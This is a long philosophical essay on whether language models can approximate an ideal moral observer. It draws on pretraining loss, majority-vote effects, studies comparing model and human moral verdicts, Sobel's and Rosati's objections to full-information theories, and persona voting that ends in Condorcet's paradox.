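Nobody mentioned so far defends a language model as an ideal judge without reservation, but several of them rely on the same considerations. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* summarises the common expectation that such advisors, free from human prejudice and with greater capacity to process information, would be more consistent, impartial and rational than human ones. Even *Rage against the authority machines*, which argues that people should not defer to machines on moral questions and prefers a Socratic advisor that helps users to reason for themselves, grants that language models may know more than people about the relevant facts and may not share their biases. Put together and spelled out, the argument is this:

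1. An ideal judge's verdict either makes a moral or evaluative claim true or is good evidence that it is true.
2. A language model has learnt more of the facts that bear on moral questions than any one person knows.
3. From what people have written about their lives, it has also learnt enough about what those lives are like to do the work of vivid imagination.
4. It has no stake in the cases it judges and treats like cases alike, or developers can train it to.
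5. Its verdicts reflect what human beings would approve of if they were informed, imaginative and impartial, and not just what people most often write or what raters like to read.
6. The more of these qualities a judge has, the closer its verdicts come to an ideal judge's.
7. Therefore a language model's verdicts come closer to an ideal judge's than most people's do, and people have reason to give them weight.

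Premise 5 replaces what people supplied directly in the older designs. Giubilini and Savulescu's user supplies her own principles, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's participants supply their choices, but a language model's approvals must come from its training. Someone who claims only that a model can predict an ideal judge may give up premises 3 and 4 as descriptions of the model itself, since a predictor need not be imaginative or impartial. The argument then depends almost entirely on premise 5.

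Premise 6 is more doubtful than it looks. Campbell's vindictive observer becomes a worse judge as his imagination improves. More information can also mislead a judge. One who learns that Ruth's mother has fallen twice, but not that her doctor has since changed the pills that made her dizzy, may end up further from the right verdict than one who knows neither fact.

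## Does learning from human text lead towards an ideal judge's verdicts?

A language model can approximate an ideal judge only if its verdicts reflect what people would approve of if they were informed, imaginative and impartial. In pretraining, developers instead train a base model to predict text.

### What pretraining rewards

For a text made up of the words w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, training adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss:

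L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next word, given all the words before it. The better the model predicted the text, the smaller the loss. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) gives figures from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. After the words "the best type of pet is a", the model put 59.49% on "dog", 18.74% on "cat" and 0.72% on "horse". These figures describe how people finish the sentence rather than which pet is best.

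The same applies to moral verdicts. Suppose the training text contains thousands of discussions of cases like Ruth's, of which 60% end with the word "wrong" and 40% with "fine", and suppose an ideal judge would say "fine". A model that gives "wrong" a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.67 on that last word (using natural logarithms), the lowest possible. A model that gave "fine" a probability of 90% would be much closer to the ideal judge, but its loss would be 1.42, and further training would move it back towards 60% "wrong".

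Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a general version of this. They imagine k authors, each of whom answers a question x in various ways with various probabilities, and each of whom is as likely as any other to have written a given answer. The model with the smallest loss reproduces the authors' average:

p(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ pᵢ(y | x)

If its answers were marked, a model that answers in these proportions would get the authors' average mark, which can't be higher than the best author's mark. Larger models should come closer to this average, and there is some evidence that they do. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas about who should live or die, and measured how far their preferences were from people's. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a reduction of about a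 fifth in that distance. However, moving closer to people's actual preferences only sometimes means moving closer to an ideal judge's.

The loss determines what a model has to predict, but developers don't know how the model does this. Learning what thoughtful columnists pay attention to may help it predict what one will write about Ruth. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies which suggest that models pick up moral abstractions from text that nobody has labelled as moral or immoral. It also cites studies that found these abstractions brittle, with gaps between the principles a model states and its judgements of particular cases. So a model may have learnt a good deal about what informed and impartial people approve of, but pretraining doesn't specifically train it to answer as they would. Something else has to bring out the better answers. Independent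 errors might cancel, a prompt might pick out careful writers, the model might combine what different texts say, or post-training might change its verdicts.

### Averaging out errors

When a model writes, software picks each word using the model's probabilities and a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software draws words in proportion to their probabilities, so 60% of the answers from the model above are that it is wrong for Ruth to go. Near zero, the software takes the most probable word every time, so the answer is always that it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove that this amounts to a majority vote among the people who wrote the training text.

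They tested the idea on chess by training small models on the moves and results of online games, leaving out players above a set rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500 when the temperature was close to zero. At that temperature a model nearly always picks its most likely move, which works like a vote among the players it learned from. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the vote removes most of their blunders.

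In a simple example, 1,001 people independently judge ten moral questions, each with two possible answers. On seven of the questions, each person has a 60% chance of matching the ideal judge's verdict. On the other three, a shared bias reduces that chance to 40%. A single person will average 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. On each of the seven unbiased questions, about 601 people will be right, and the chance that fewer than half are right is below one in a billion. On each biased question, only about 400 will be right, and the majority is almost certain to be wrong.

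| | Seven ordinary questions | Three biased questions | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| Majority of 1,001 | almost 100% | almost 0% | about 70% |

The vote gains sixteen points overall, but on the three biased questions it does worse than a person picked at random, and adding more judges doesn't change this. People split about 60 to 40 on all ten questions, so no one could tell from the totals alone which three the majority got wrong. If the bias is a prejudice that a whole society shares, these are also the questions on which people most need a better judge than themselves.

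Real text is less favourable than this example. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on statements by simulated experts about invented people and places. With 100 experts, each right about only a fifth of the facts, a model still answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' errors were spread over many different names, so the roughly twenty experts who were right about a fact outnumbered those who gave any one wrong answer. But if the only possible answers are "wrong" and "permissible", there is one mistaken answer and all the errors fall on it. Writers also aren't independent. They read the same books and repeat one another, so a thousand posts that pass on the same sermon count as about one vote. Abreu and colleagues say that non-experts often have the same misconceptions. People may also express the majority view in twenty different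 ways and the minority view in one stock phrase, in which case the most probable single phrase expresses the minority view.

In the chess experiment, a model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 played no better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because a player rated 1,000 is roughly a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same relation doesn't hold between 1,500 players and 2,000 players. If that's right, averaging leads towards an ideal judge only to the extent that people are already ideal judges with some noise added. Averaging can cancel out the effects of bad moods and private grudges, but not young writers' ignorance of what it is like to be eighty-three and afraid of the stairs, since nearly all of them share it.

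### Prompting for a careful judge

A user can prompt a base model to imitate better authors than the average one. If her prompt begins by saying that a judge who knows all the facts and has no connection with either sibling is about to consider the case, the model will continue as texts with such openings usually do, which excludes most of the angry posts from the average. Abreu and colleagues call the underlying effect skill selection. A model can outperform two authors in this way only if each tends to write more often about the questions he answers better. Lawyers, for instance, write more about law than other people do. In a second experiment, a model could become highly accurate even when each simulated expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

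On moral questions this condition holds only in part. Most people who write at length about looking after an old parent have done it, so they know more than the average person about what it involves. But many of them write because they are still furious with a brother or sister. The experience that informs writers often gives them a stake in the question, so a prompt that leads a model to draw on their knowledge will also lead it to draw on their grievances.

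A prompt also selects texts by how they sound. American judges before the Civil War enforced slavery in calm and learned opinions, so asking for calm and learning won't filter them out. Neuman distinguishes three things a model may reproduce when asked to speak from a certain standpoint: the vocabulary, the average opinions, or the pattern of priorities and trade-offs behind them. Only the last would be much use in an impartial judge, and the vocabulary is by far the easiest to reproduce. The same sensitivity to context also lets irrelevant material affect a model's judgements. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Zhang (2026) shifted models' moral judgements by over 30% with emotional pictures and stories unrelated to the case.

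Even perfect selection could only choose from texts written by people who weren't ideal judges. It could give Ruth the most careful person's thinking on each part of her problem, which might be better than the advice of any one person she could find, but it couldn't take her beyond what some careful person had already thought.

### Inference, and whether moral truths form a system

To go further, a model would have to reach verdicts that none of the writers of its training text reached. With facts, this seems possible. Suppose one text explains that a certain pill makes old people dizzy, and another that a second fall often destroys a person's confidence about living alone. Neither mentions Ruth's mother, but a model that combines them can infer that changing her pills might do more for her than either of her children could by staying. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill generalisation",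 and say it depends on the experts' knowledge having a shared structure, so that what one expert knows can be combined with what another knows.

Queloz doubts that moral truths have such a structure. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that there is a "relatively simple web of truth" in the world, in which true things are connected and lies are not. If so, a model could infer the truths it lacks from those it has. Queloz illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, which is roughly that of a noughts-and-crosses grid with a single cross in it. Anyone who knows that the cross is in the middle row, but not in the last square of that row, can work out that it isn't in the last column, even if that statement is missing from every source. The connections also help to expose falsehoods. A detective can catch witnesses who have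 agreed on a false story, because sooner or later it conflicts with something he has established independently.

Value pluralists hold that there are several basic values, that some of these conflict by their nature, and that no common scale or fixed ranking settles the conflicts. On this view, it may be true both that Ruth owes it to her mother to stay and that she owes it to herself to go. When two statements about geography conflict, somebody has made a mistake, but here perhaps nobody has, and Ruth simply faces a hard choice. Choosing one option doesn't make the other claim false. It leaves her with regret, or with a reason to make amends, for example by paying for a carer and coming home every month if she goes.

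If pluralists are right, a model can't assume that when two moral statements conflict, one of them is wrong, and it can't derive a missing verdict from the verdicts it has. A model that made the moral claims in its training text consistent would discard some truths. Queloz discusses a system called Kaleido, which lists the values, rights and duties that bear on a situation and marks whether each supports or opposes the act. The list keeps the conflicts visible and could remind Ruth of something she had overlooked, but it doesn't make it possible to derive the missing verdicts. He adds that when values conflict, the person who has to act must judge which matters more to her, and that no adviser can do this for her. A defender of ideal observer theory could accept this as a point about how Ruth decides, and still hold that the observer's reaction determines whether it is wrong for her to go.

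Queloz makes his conclusion depend on how far pluralism is true, and many philosophers reject pluralism. A utilitarian thinks there is one basic value, so apparent conflicts between values can be settled by adding up amounts of that one value. Some moral inferences also seem safe on any view. Someone who agrees that a patient's race should not affect who gets a kidney should say the same about a postcode that merely stands in for race.

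Someone who wants a model only to predict an ideal judge has a better reply. Prediction needs regularities in the judge's reactions, and these can exist without logical connections between the things the judge approves of. Nobody can deduce from Martin's fondness for marmalade that he will like olives, but someone who has cooked for him for years will often guess right. Queloz quotes a passage in which David Wiggins and Bernard Williams come close to allowing for this. They say that there is no hidden moral order for a theory to uncover, unless its principles home in on "a mental reality", the moral consciousness from which they come. If moral truth is response-dependent, the predictor has to get a mental reality right. However, the regularities in the training text belong to actual people, and nothing in Firth's theory guarantees that the same regularities would hold for someone who knows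 everything.

### Correcting human reactions without assuming the answer

If moral facts were independent of anyone's responses, human text would be evidence of them only to the extent that people are good at detecting them, which would be hard to show. If moral facts are response-dependent, human text is more closely connected to them. In the same way, if sweetness is a matter of how sugar tastes to ordinary people, their reports are the right kind of evidence for it. Firth's observer has a normal human psychology, and human writing is full of reactions that come from that psychology.

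However, the reactions come from people who are often ignorant or partial, and the text doesn't label which ones to discount. A developer who discounts the reactions that seem morally mistaken to her is using her own moral views to correct everyone else's. Firth's list helps her avoid this, because she can ask whether a writer knew the facts or had something to gain without first deciding whether he was right. The researchers who model kidney choices take a similar approach when they tell a participant that drinking did not cause a patient's disease and then see whether the participant's choice changes.

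Ordinary writing contains rougher versions of that experiment. People describe how they thought a sister selfish until they had to move for work themselves, or how they supported a policy until they met someone it had hurt. From many such accounts, a model might learn how opinions tend to change as people find out more, and might then extend that trend further than any of the writers did. This seems the most promising way to use human text to correct its own errors. But people also change their minds because they have grown bitter or found new friends, and they usually describe that as learning too. To tell these cases apart, the model needs a standard for what counts as learning, which a philosopher or a developer has to supply.

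### Post-training on ratings and principles

In post-training, developers supply a standard directly, through ratings or written principles. Queloz describes how they may ask annotators to prefer answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, then train a second model to predict those preferences so that it can score far more answers than people could read.

All this improves a model's verdicts if the annotators, or the people who write the principles, are closer to an ideal judge than the average author is. They may well be, since many people can recognise a fair answer that they could not have written, and an annotator comparing two replies about strangers has less at stake than Martin does. But if the annotators share the bias on the three questions in the earlier example, their rankings will teach the model the wrong answer to all three. A drafter who recognised the bias could correct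 all three answers with a one-sentence principle, but the model would have contributed nothing to the correction. Neuman asks who supplies the demonstrations and whose preferences count, and says that a system trained to win the approval of a pool of raters is aligned with that procedure and not necessarily with justice. If a large majority of a population supported a discriminatory policy, a model that matched the population's ratings would support it too.

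Firth's ban on moral terms in the definition of "right" creates a further difficulty. Suppose someone proposes that an act is right if a certain post-trained model would approve of it. The model's approvals depend on what annotators called harmful or dishonest, and on principles that use similar terms. If the annotators' answers count because they are *correct*, the definition contains a moral term and is circular. The definition avoids circularity if any answers they give would count, but then "right" means roughly "approved of by the people the model's developer hired". Firth wanted to keep such hidden references to particular groups out of ethics. Either way, a model trained like this cannot be the judge whose reactions constitute moral truth on his theory.

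This objection doesn't apply to a model that only predicts the ideal judge's verdicts. A developer can use moral ratings to adjust such a model without defining rightness, just as people can check one thermometer against another without defining temperature. But the model's predictions then aren't independent evidence for the views used to adjust it. Suppose the drafters' principles allow adult children to put their careers first, and the model then predicts that Ruth may take the job. The drafters can't count this as further support for their view, because the prediction reflects the principles they wrote. Similarly, a thermometer set to match a faulty one can't confirm the faulty one's readings.

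Developers could reduce the problem by having annotators judge only non-moral qualities, such as whether an answer ignored a fact about the mother's health, or whether the verdict would change if Martin had the job offer instead. This would keep to the spirit of Firth's list, and the approvals would still come from the human text. But the model wouldn't learn from these judgments how to weigh a mother's safety against a daughter's career when it is fully aware of both, and the training text contains a wide range of opinions on that.

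### How closely models match people

Nobody has an ideal judge's verdicts, so researchers have compared models' verdicts with people's. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues built Delphi, an early system that gave moral verdicts on short descriptions of everyday situations. It learnt from a very large collection of human judgements, and people typed more than a million situations into its public demonstration. Delphi was specialised for this task, but general-purpose models now do similar work.

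Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared several language models with people on 500 short items, such as whether an act is wrong or an excuse is reasonable. Three people judged each item, and the researchers used the majority's answer as the benchmark, though they stated that it was not the moral truth. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority's answer on 88.3% to 88.9% of the items. The annotators agreed with one another about as often, on 88.1%.

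The value of this agreement depends on whether the majority was right. In the example of the 1,001 judges, a model that sided with the majority on every question would be wrong on all three biased questions. Machidon and colleagues also asked people and models why they called everyday acts wrong, and had them choose from ten principles, such as harm, promise-keeping and respect. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the overlap in their choices averaged 0.42 between two people, 0.69 between two of the three leading models, and only 0.35 between people and models. The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. But if people and models reach the same verdicts for different reasons, their agreement on familiar cases is weaker evidence that they would agree on unfamiliar ones.

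Models are better than most people at noticing which moral concerns a text expresses. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compared models with nearly 700 people who had made more than 250,000 annotations on over 100,000 tweets, news extracts and Reddit comments. They had marked whether each text expressed a concern with care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Because the annotators often disagreed, Skorski and Landowska used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's reliability and the most probable true label together, rather than treating the majority as correct. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators. On average they missed 19.4% of the concerns that were present, against 52.7% for people, though they also reported concerns that weren't there somewhat more often (16.1% against 10.1%).

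This is an advantage for a would-be judge, because a person who overlooks that Martin's complaint is about fairness as well as tiredness will probably judge it badly. But recognising a moral concern doesn't settle whether it should prevail. For example, "loyalty" is the correct label for a text that expresses loyalty to a cruel leader. The estimated labels also come from the annotators, so the method could not reveal a concern that nearly all of them had been trained to miss.

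Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to Ruth's case in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Many of these posts were probably in models' training data, and models tend to side with the narrator, so the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to retell each story without the forum's distinctive style. They kept only the retellings that the same model never identified as coming from the forum, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements. They then put each dilemma to a model as many times as there were human judgements of it, and compared how the model's answers split with how the human judgements did.

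The GPT models tested, all now old, differed from people by 25 percentage points on average, and Claude models by 28. If half the commenters had excused Ruth, a typical GPT model might have excused her in a quarter or three-quarters of its answers. Pooling the answers of several models reduced the gap to 22 points. The models agreed with the commenters when the commenters were almost unanimous, but the gap grew to about 34 points for the GPT models when the commenters split nearly evenly, since these models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

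That gap is a defect in a model meant to represent the range of human opinion. It may not be one in an approximate ideal judge, since an ideal observer would have a single reaction to Ruth's going, however the commenters divided. But a model that always took the majority's side would also show a large gap whenever the vote was close, so the measure can't distinguish a model that has found the better answer from one that has settled on the more common answer or the wrong one. The models' reasons are more worrying. An ideal judge with full information ought to take more considerations into account than the commenters in a Reddit thread do, but ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values the models mentioned, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2% of theirs.

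Russo and colleagues then tried different prompts. Including the age and sex of a typical commenter did no better than asking the GPT models directly. Prompts worked better when they included a few values, drawn at random according to how often people mention them when they discuss that kind of dilemma. These prompts never revealed the commenters' verdicts, but the average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and on 300 new dilemmas it fell from 24 to 11. Models can evidently predict a crowd's verdicts fairly well when given the crowd's values. Russo and colleagues learned what the crowd values by counting the values mentioned in its comments, but this method can't be used for an ideal judge because there are no comments by one.

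## Can a judge that has only read about lives know what they are like?

The case for language models as approximate ideal judges assumes that a model can learn enough from people's writing about their lives to substitute for vividly imagining those lives. In the mid-1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that even an ideal advisor could not know different lives well enough to compare them. The advisor they considered could live the lives as well as read about them, which makes it much better equipped than any language model, which can only read.

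### Facts about a life and what it is like to live it

Suppose Ruth reads about the city before she decides whether to take the job. She learns what the rents are, how early it gets dark in January, and how many newcomers say in surveys that they are lonely after six months. She could have all of this right and still not know what it is like to come home to a flat there on a dark evening, with nobody to ring except a brother who is angry with her.

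Philosophers disagree about whether knowing what something is like is a separate kind of knowledge. Stephen Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, leaves the question open and allows that such knowledge may be ordinary physical information represented in a special way. For ideal advisor theories, the important question is whether anyone can acquire this knowledge without having the experience.

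Some of these theories require knowledge of what lives are like more explicitly than others. crazy88 and a co-author collect several definitions in *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*. The economist John Harsanyi asked for all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. Rawls also wanted people to consider what it would be like to carry out each of their possible plans, and Railton wanted the advisor to be "fully and vividly informed".

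Campbell gives an example that helps explain the stronger demand. Jackie believes she has a happy marriage, but her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. After seeing a film about a woman in the same position, Jackie tells a friend that the woman's life is pitiable and that her own would not be worth living if this happened to her. That afternoon she comes home and finds her husband and sister together. Once she is living the life she pitied, she may judge it less harshly, because she notices friendships, pleasures and projects that she had undervalued.

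At the cinema, Jackie already knew the most important fact about the woman's life. Being in that position herself changed her judgement. Campbell doesn't assume that the later judgement is better. Jackie may have been cold and hasty about the woman in the film, or she may now be protecting herself from the truth. Like Jackie at the cinema, a language model judging Ruth's possible lives always judges them without having lived them.

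### Sobel's argument

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that it is unworkable to identify a person's well-being with what she would prefer if fully informed. As crazy88 and a co-author explain, he relies on the claims that only someone who has experienced certain lives can evaluate them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

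Suppose Ruth-Plus, the fully informed version of Ruth, has to compare a life in the city with a life near her mother. If Sobel's first claim is right, reading detailed reports of both would not be enough, because the reports would leave out something she could learn only by living those lives.

The judge could instead live both lives, one after the other, and remember the first throughout the second. But her memories of the first would change the second. While she sat with her mother, she would miss friends from the city whom the actual Ruth, if she stayed, would never have met. In Campbell's simpler example, all of someone's possible lives include the year 1963, and the news of President Kennedy's assassination would have its full effect on the judge only the first time she heard it.

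To avoid this, Ruth-Plus could forget the first life before the second began, and recover all her memories at the end. Sobel thinks this is the most plausible way for an advisor to get the experience she needs. Ruth-Plus would then live each life as Ruth would have lived it, but she could compare them only once she remembered both. Suddenly remembering thirty quiet years near her mother, alongside thirty ambitious years in the city, might be very unlike living either. She would have lived each life without knowing the other, so she would be comparing them from a perspective she had in neither.

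Sobel adds that the process might drive her mad. Defining an ideal judge as sane would not solve this problem if anyone enough like Ruth to speak for her would go mad, because then no one could qualify as her judge.

Two further objections don't depend on forgetting. The first is that people's outlooks change as they age, so Ruth-Plus at twenty and Ruth-Plus at fifty may give different advice. Choosing one age seems arbitrary, and combining advice from several ages requires some way to weigh one Ruth's wishes against another's. The second is that an advisor who has known a nearly perfect existence may decide that the actual Ruth would be better off dead. Someone might feel the same about her own future after an accident that had badly damaged her mind. In both cases the verdict may reflect the contrast with what came before more than how good the life is.

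### Rosati and the chameleon

Rosati argued in 1995 that no single person could fully appreciate every life. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) explains the argument by contrasting choosing a life with choosing an ice cream. Someone who tries liquorice and then peach has the same tastes throughout, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of stubborn obtuseness is partly choosing which sensibilities to have.

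The advisor can fully appreciate the sympathetic life only if she feels what other people's troubles mean to them, and the obtuse life only if she is someone those troubles don't affect. To do both, she would have to change her personality to suit each life, and it is hard to see what personality she would have left to prefer one life to the other. Norlin thinks this shows that such an advisor is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible. Rosati also asked why an actual person should care what such an advisor wanted for her.

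Don Loeb reached similar conclusions in the same year in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995). One of his objections, as Campbell reports it, is that living lives over and over might make the judge bored, bitter or indifferent. A judge with a sturdier personality who is nothing like Ruth might avoid this, but Loeb explains that appointing one would give up much of what makes the theories attractive. People like the idea that a person's good depends on something in her. If her good had no connection with what moves her, it would be unclear why she should take an interest in it. So the judge has to be enough like Ruth to share her concerns, but also has to understand lives that would have given her different ones.

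### How good does the comparison have to be?

These arguments show at most that an advisor will get some comparisons wrong. Many comparisons are easy. Someone who has never broken a leg can tell that a week in hospital with a broken leg would be worse than a week at the seaside with friends. An advisor who was right about most pairs of lives and unsure about the rest would still be useful to Ruth.

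Whether such an advisor is acceptable depends on whether a theory uses the advisor to define a person's good or only to find it. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, a definition has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, whereas a technique for finding a person's good needs only reasonable accuracy. If Ruth-Plus's wishes constitute Ruth's good, there is no independent fact for Ruth-Plus to get slightly wrong, and the theory has to specify which of her possible verdicts counts. If her wishes only track Ruth's good, Sobel has given reasons to expect some errors, and people can ask how large they are.

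Campbell tries to show that they could be very small. He imagines a judge who can enter any of a person's possible lives, as in a dream so absorbing that she forgets she is dreaming, and who remembers it clearly when she wakes. She can do this as often as she likes. She compares the lives two at a time and says which felt better. A life gets two points for each win, one if she can't tell the two apart, and none for a loss.

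The points help because a judge may be unable to tell either of two lives from a third, yet still be able to tell the two apart. Suppose she can't tell life X from life Y, or Y from Z, but is sure that X felt better than Z. Then X gets three points, Y two and Z one, which puts the lives in a sensible order. Loeb's worry about boredom does not arise, because the judge forgets earlier lives when she enters a new one.

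Campbell argues that people can compare experiences they cannot fully appreciate at the same moment. He concedes to Rosati that nobody could fully appreciate a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it at once, but the same is true of chocolate and strawberry ice cream, and people can still say which they prefer. He thinks his judge would do better than someone trying thirty-one flavours in a shop, who may have forgotten the fifth by the end and will rate a flavour higher after lima bean than after mint chocolate chip.

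However, Campbell's judge only has to say how satisfying each life felt from the inside. He expects any competent judge to give the same answer, because the feeling is part of the life. He doesn't ask the judge which life she would want the person to have, and he accepts that the answers to the two questions might differ. If Ruth would have enjoyed life most as a murderer, Ruth-Plus could know this and still not want it for her. Campbell grants that the demand for a standpoint from which to choose has more force against theories like Railton's, in which the advisor's wishes matter. So he has a good reply to Sobel about pleasure. But if part of what Ruth wants is to be a loyal daughter, Ruth-Plus needs more than a ranking of how the two lives feel.

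Anton Tupa, who defended a desire-based theory of well-being in 2006, questions whether the judge needs to adopt the point of view of each life. He thinks she could know as a matter of fact what a life is like, and doubts that experiencing it would add anything important to her evaluation. Ruth-Plus, for example, might know how lonely the first winter would be, for how many weeks, and whether the loneliness would lift in spring.

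This reply helps the case for a language model as a judge the most, because a model has learnt everything it knows about feelings from statements. A critic could object that someone who has never been lonely can know that one winter is lonelier than another without knowing how much loneliness is worth accepting for a good job. But people who have experienced both disagree about that trade-off, so experience doesn't settle it either.

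The simplest reply is to require the advisor to have less information. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know about the options. If it means everything the person herself can know, the advisor never has to become a chameleon. Rosati herself writes approvingly of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and knows the information available to her. For Ruth, these conditions might mean spending a week in the city in January, talking to people who moved there, and deciding after the row with Martin has died down.

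A language model could help Ruth with some of this, for example by suggesting questions to ask the people who moved. But a modest advisor has less authority. If Ruth could not know before she went that she would grow to love the city, the advisor may not know it either, and may advise her not to go.

### What a model can learn from reports

Psychologists distinguish understanding how someone feels from feeling it with them. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, calls these cognitive empathy and affective empathy. Firth's observer needs at least cognitive empathy, and perhaps some affective empathy, since omnipercipience means imagining other people's experiences vividly. A language model could have cognitive empathy without affective empathy. Street reported that some models matched or outperformed people on some tests of inferring mental states, though the results overall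 were mixed. Later models are far more capable, but a high score on such a test would still be evidence only of cognitive empathy.

Street also warned that models may misread people because language is ambiguous and conveys only some kinds of information. People misread one another even when they can see faces and hear tone of voice. In one of Street's examples, a user complains about her boss, and the model infers that she wants to send him a resignation email when she only wants to ask him for clarification about a new project.

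Reports can also mislead when the writers are honest and clear. Campbell cites an experiment in which people worked for three hours in a simulated office, some with low-level noise and some in quiet. Physical and behavioural measures showed more stress in the noisy office, but the two groups reported similar levels of stress. A judge who relied on the workers' accounts would conclude that the noise made no difference. A model could correct this if its training text included the measurements, but most experiences are never measured this way.

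The recent studies of models and moral text have similar limits. Skorski and Landowska found in 2025 that models missed far fewer of the moral concerns expressed in a text than people did. But a concern counted only if it showed in the words, so the study could not test whether a model can detect misery that a writer is hiding.

In 2026, Russo and colleagues found that models could predict the spread of people's verdicts on everyday quarrels fairly well when given the values people tend to mention in such cases. The people were forum commenters, most of whom knew the quarrel only from one person's post. Matching their verdicts shows that a model can predict how readers will judge a life they have read about. Sobel's first claim is that readers are badly placed to judge some lives, so a model's agreement with readers is not evidence against that claim.

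A more useful test would compare predictions with what people report once they are living the life in question. Researchers could find people who are about to move away from an ailing parent and ask them to predict how they will feel in six months. They could ask a close friend of each mover, people who have made a similar move, and a language model to make the same prediction. Six months later, they would ask the movers how they felt. The movers would need to give these answers after the model's training text had been collected, so that the model could not simply repeat them.

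The most important comparison is with the people who had made such a move. If they predicted much better than everyone else, including the model, this would support Sobel's claim that some knowledge comes only from experience. If the model did as well as they did, a judge would not need the experience to know how the move would feel, at least as far as people can report it.

Accurate predictions would not show that the model imagines anything. An insurer can use a table to predict how many eighty-three-year-olds will fall this year, though the table contains nothing about what a fall is like. A model might likewise predict loneliness from patterns in many people's accounts. That would be enough if the model only has to predict an ideal judge's verdicts, but not if it is supposed to have an ideal judge's qualities. Knowing how people feel on average after moving would not be enough either,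 because Ruth wants to know how she would feel. Her messages to the model might show that she makes friends easily, or only that she likes to say she does.

Predicting a feeling also does not settle how much that feeling should count. A model with detailed information about Jackie might correctly predict both that she would pity the woman in the film and that she would later find her own life worth living, but it would still have to decide which judgement to trust.

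### One set of weights, many personas

Pretraining is somewhat like living one life after another and remembering them all. Each batch of text adjusts the same set of numbers, the model's weights. The weights therefore carry traces of a great many lives, and what the model learned from emigrants' letters may affect what it writes in the voice of a woman who never left home.

But the model doesn't become jaded as Sobel's judge would, because predicting a diarist's shock doesn't require the model to be shocked. Its loss falls when it correctly predicts the shock in a diary entry about Kennedy's assassination, whether that is the first such diary in its training or the thousandth. After the thousandth, it will probably predict the shock better.

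A model that learns to compare lives from people's comparisons is learning from judges who have the bias that Sobel describes. Many people, such as emigrants who came home, have compared two ways of living that they had experienced themselves. But they all remembered the first while living the second, and this affected how they experienced the second. Nobody has written an account of living one life, forgetting it, living another and then recalling both.

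Separate runs of a model look more like the judge who forgets. Each run is a new conversation, with no trace of earlier ones unless the software supplies it. Ruth could ask the model in one run to write as the woman she would be after ten years in the city, and in another to write as the woman who stayed. Neither persona would know anything about the other, and each would describe its own life without comparing it to the alternative.

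Sobel's judge compares the two lives after getting her memories back. The nearest equivalent for a model is a third run that reads the other two accounts, but that run would have only reports to compare. The two personas also share one set of weights, so they may be more alike than two real Ruths with different histories. Russo and colleagues' tests give some reason to suspect this, because the models mentioned a much narrower range of values than people did.

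A language model is also the closest thing yet built to Rosati's chameleon. It can write as the sympathetic woman or the obtuse one, and switch between them mid-page. A base model has no settled personality from which to prefer either life. Post-training supplies one, so an assistant can say which life it thinks better. But that preference comes from the persona its developers gave it, not from Ruth, so it lacks the connection Loeb describes between a person's good and her own motives.

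### When the personas vote

crazy88 and the co-author suggest a way to do without a single judge. Following an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, they would simulate many versions of a person, developed from different ages and along different paths, and have these versions vote and make trades. None of them has to live more than one life, so Sobel's objections about forgetting don't apply. No member of this parliament could compare its own life with all the others from experience, as its designers concede. They also worry that members picked at random might include many whom their lives had driven mad, and that very accurate simulations might themselves have moral claims.

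A user can set up a rough version of such a parliament with a few prompts. Suppose Ruth is choosing among three lives. In life A she takes the job and settles in the city. In life B she stays near her mother. In life C she takes the job for two years and then comes home. She asks a model to write as Ruth at the end of each life and to rank all three.

| Persona | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
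| Ruth who settled in the city | A | B | C |
| Ruth who stayed | B | C | A |
| Ruth who came back | C | A | B |

Each ranking makes sense. The Ruth who settled thinks going and coming back would have been the worst of the three choices. The Ruth who stayed is glad she did, but would rather have come home after two years than not at all. The Ruth who came back thinks two years was right, but would rather have gone for good than never have gone.

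When they vote on two lives at a time, A beats B by two votes to one, because the Ruth who settled and the Ruth who came back both prefer A. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. So whichever life Ruth picks, two of her three advisors would have preferred the same other life. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

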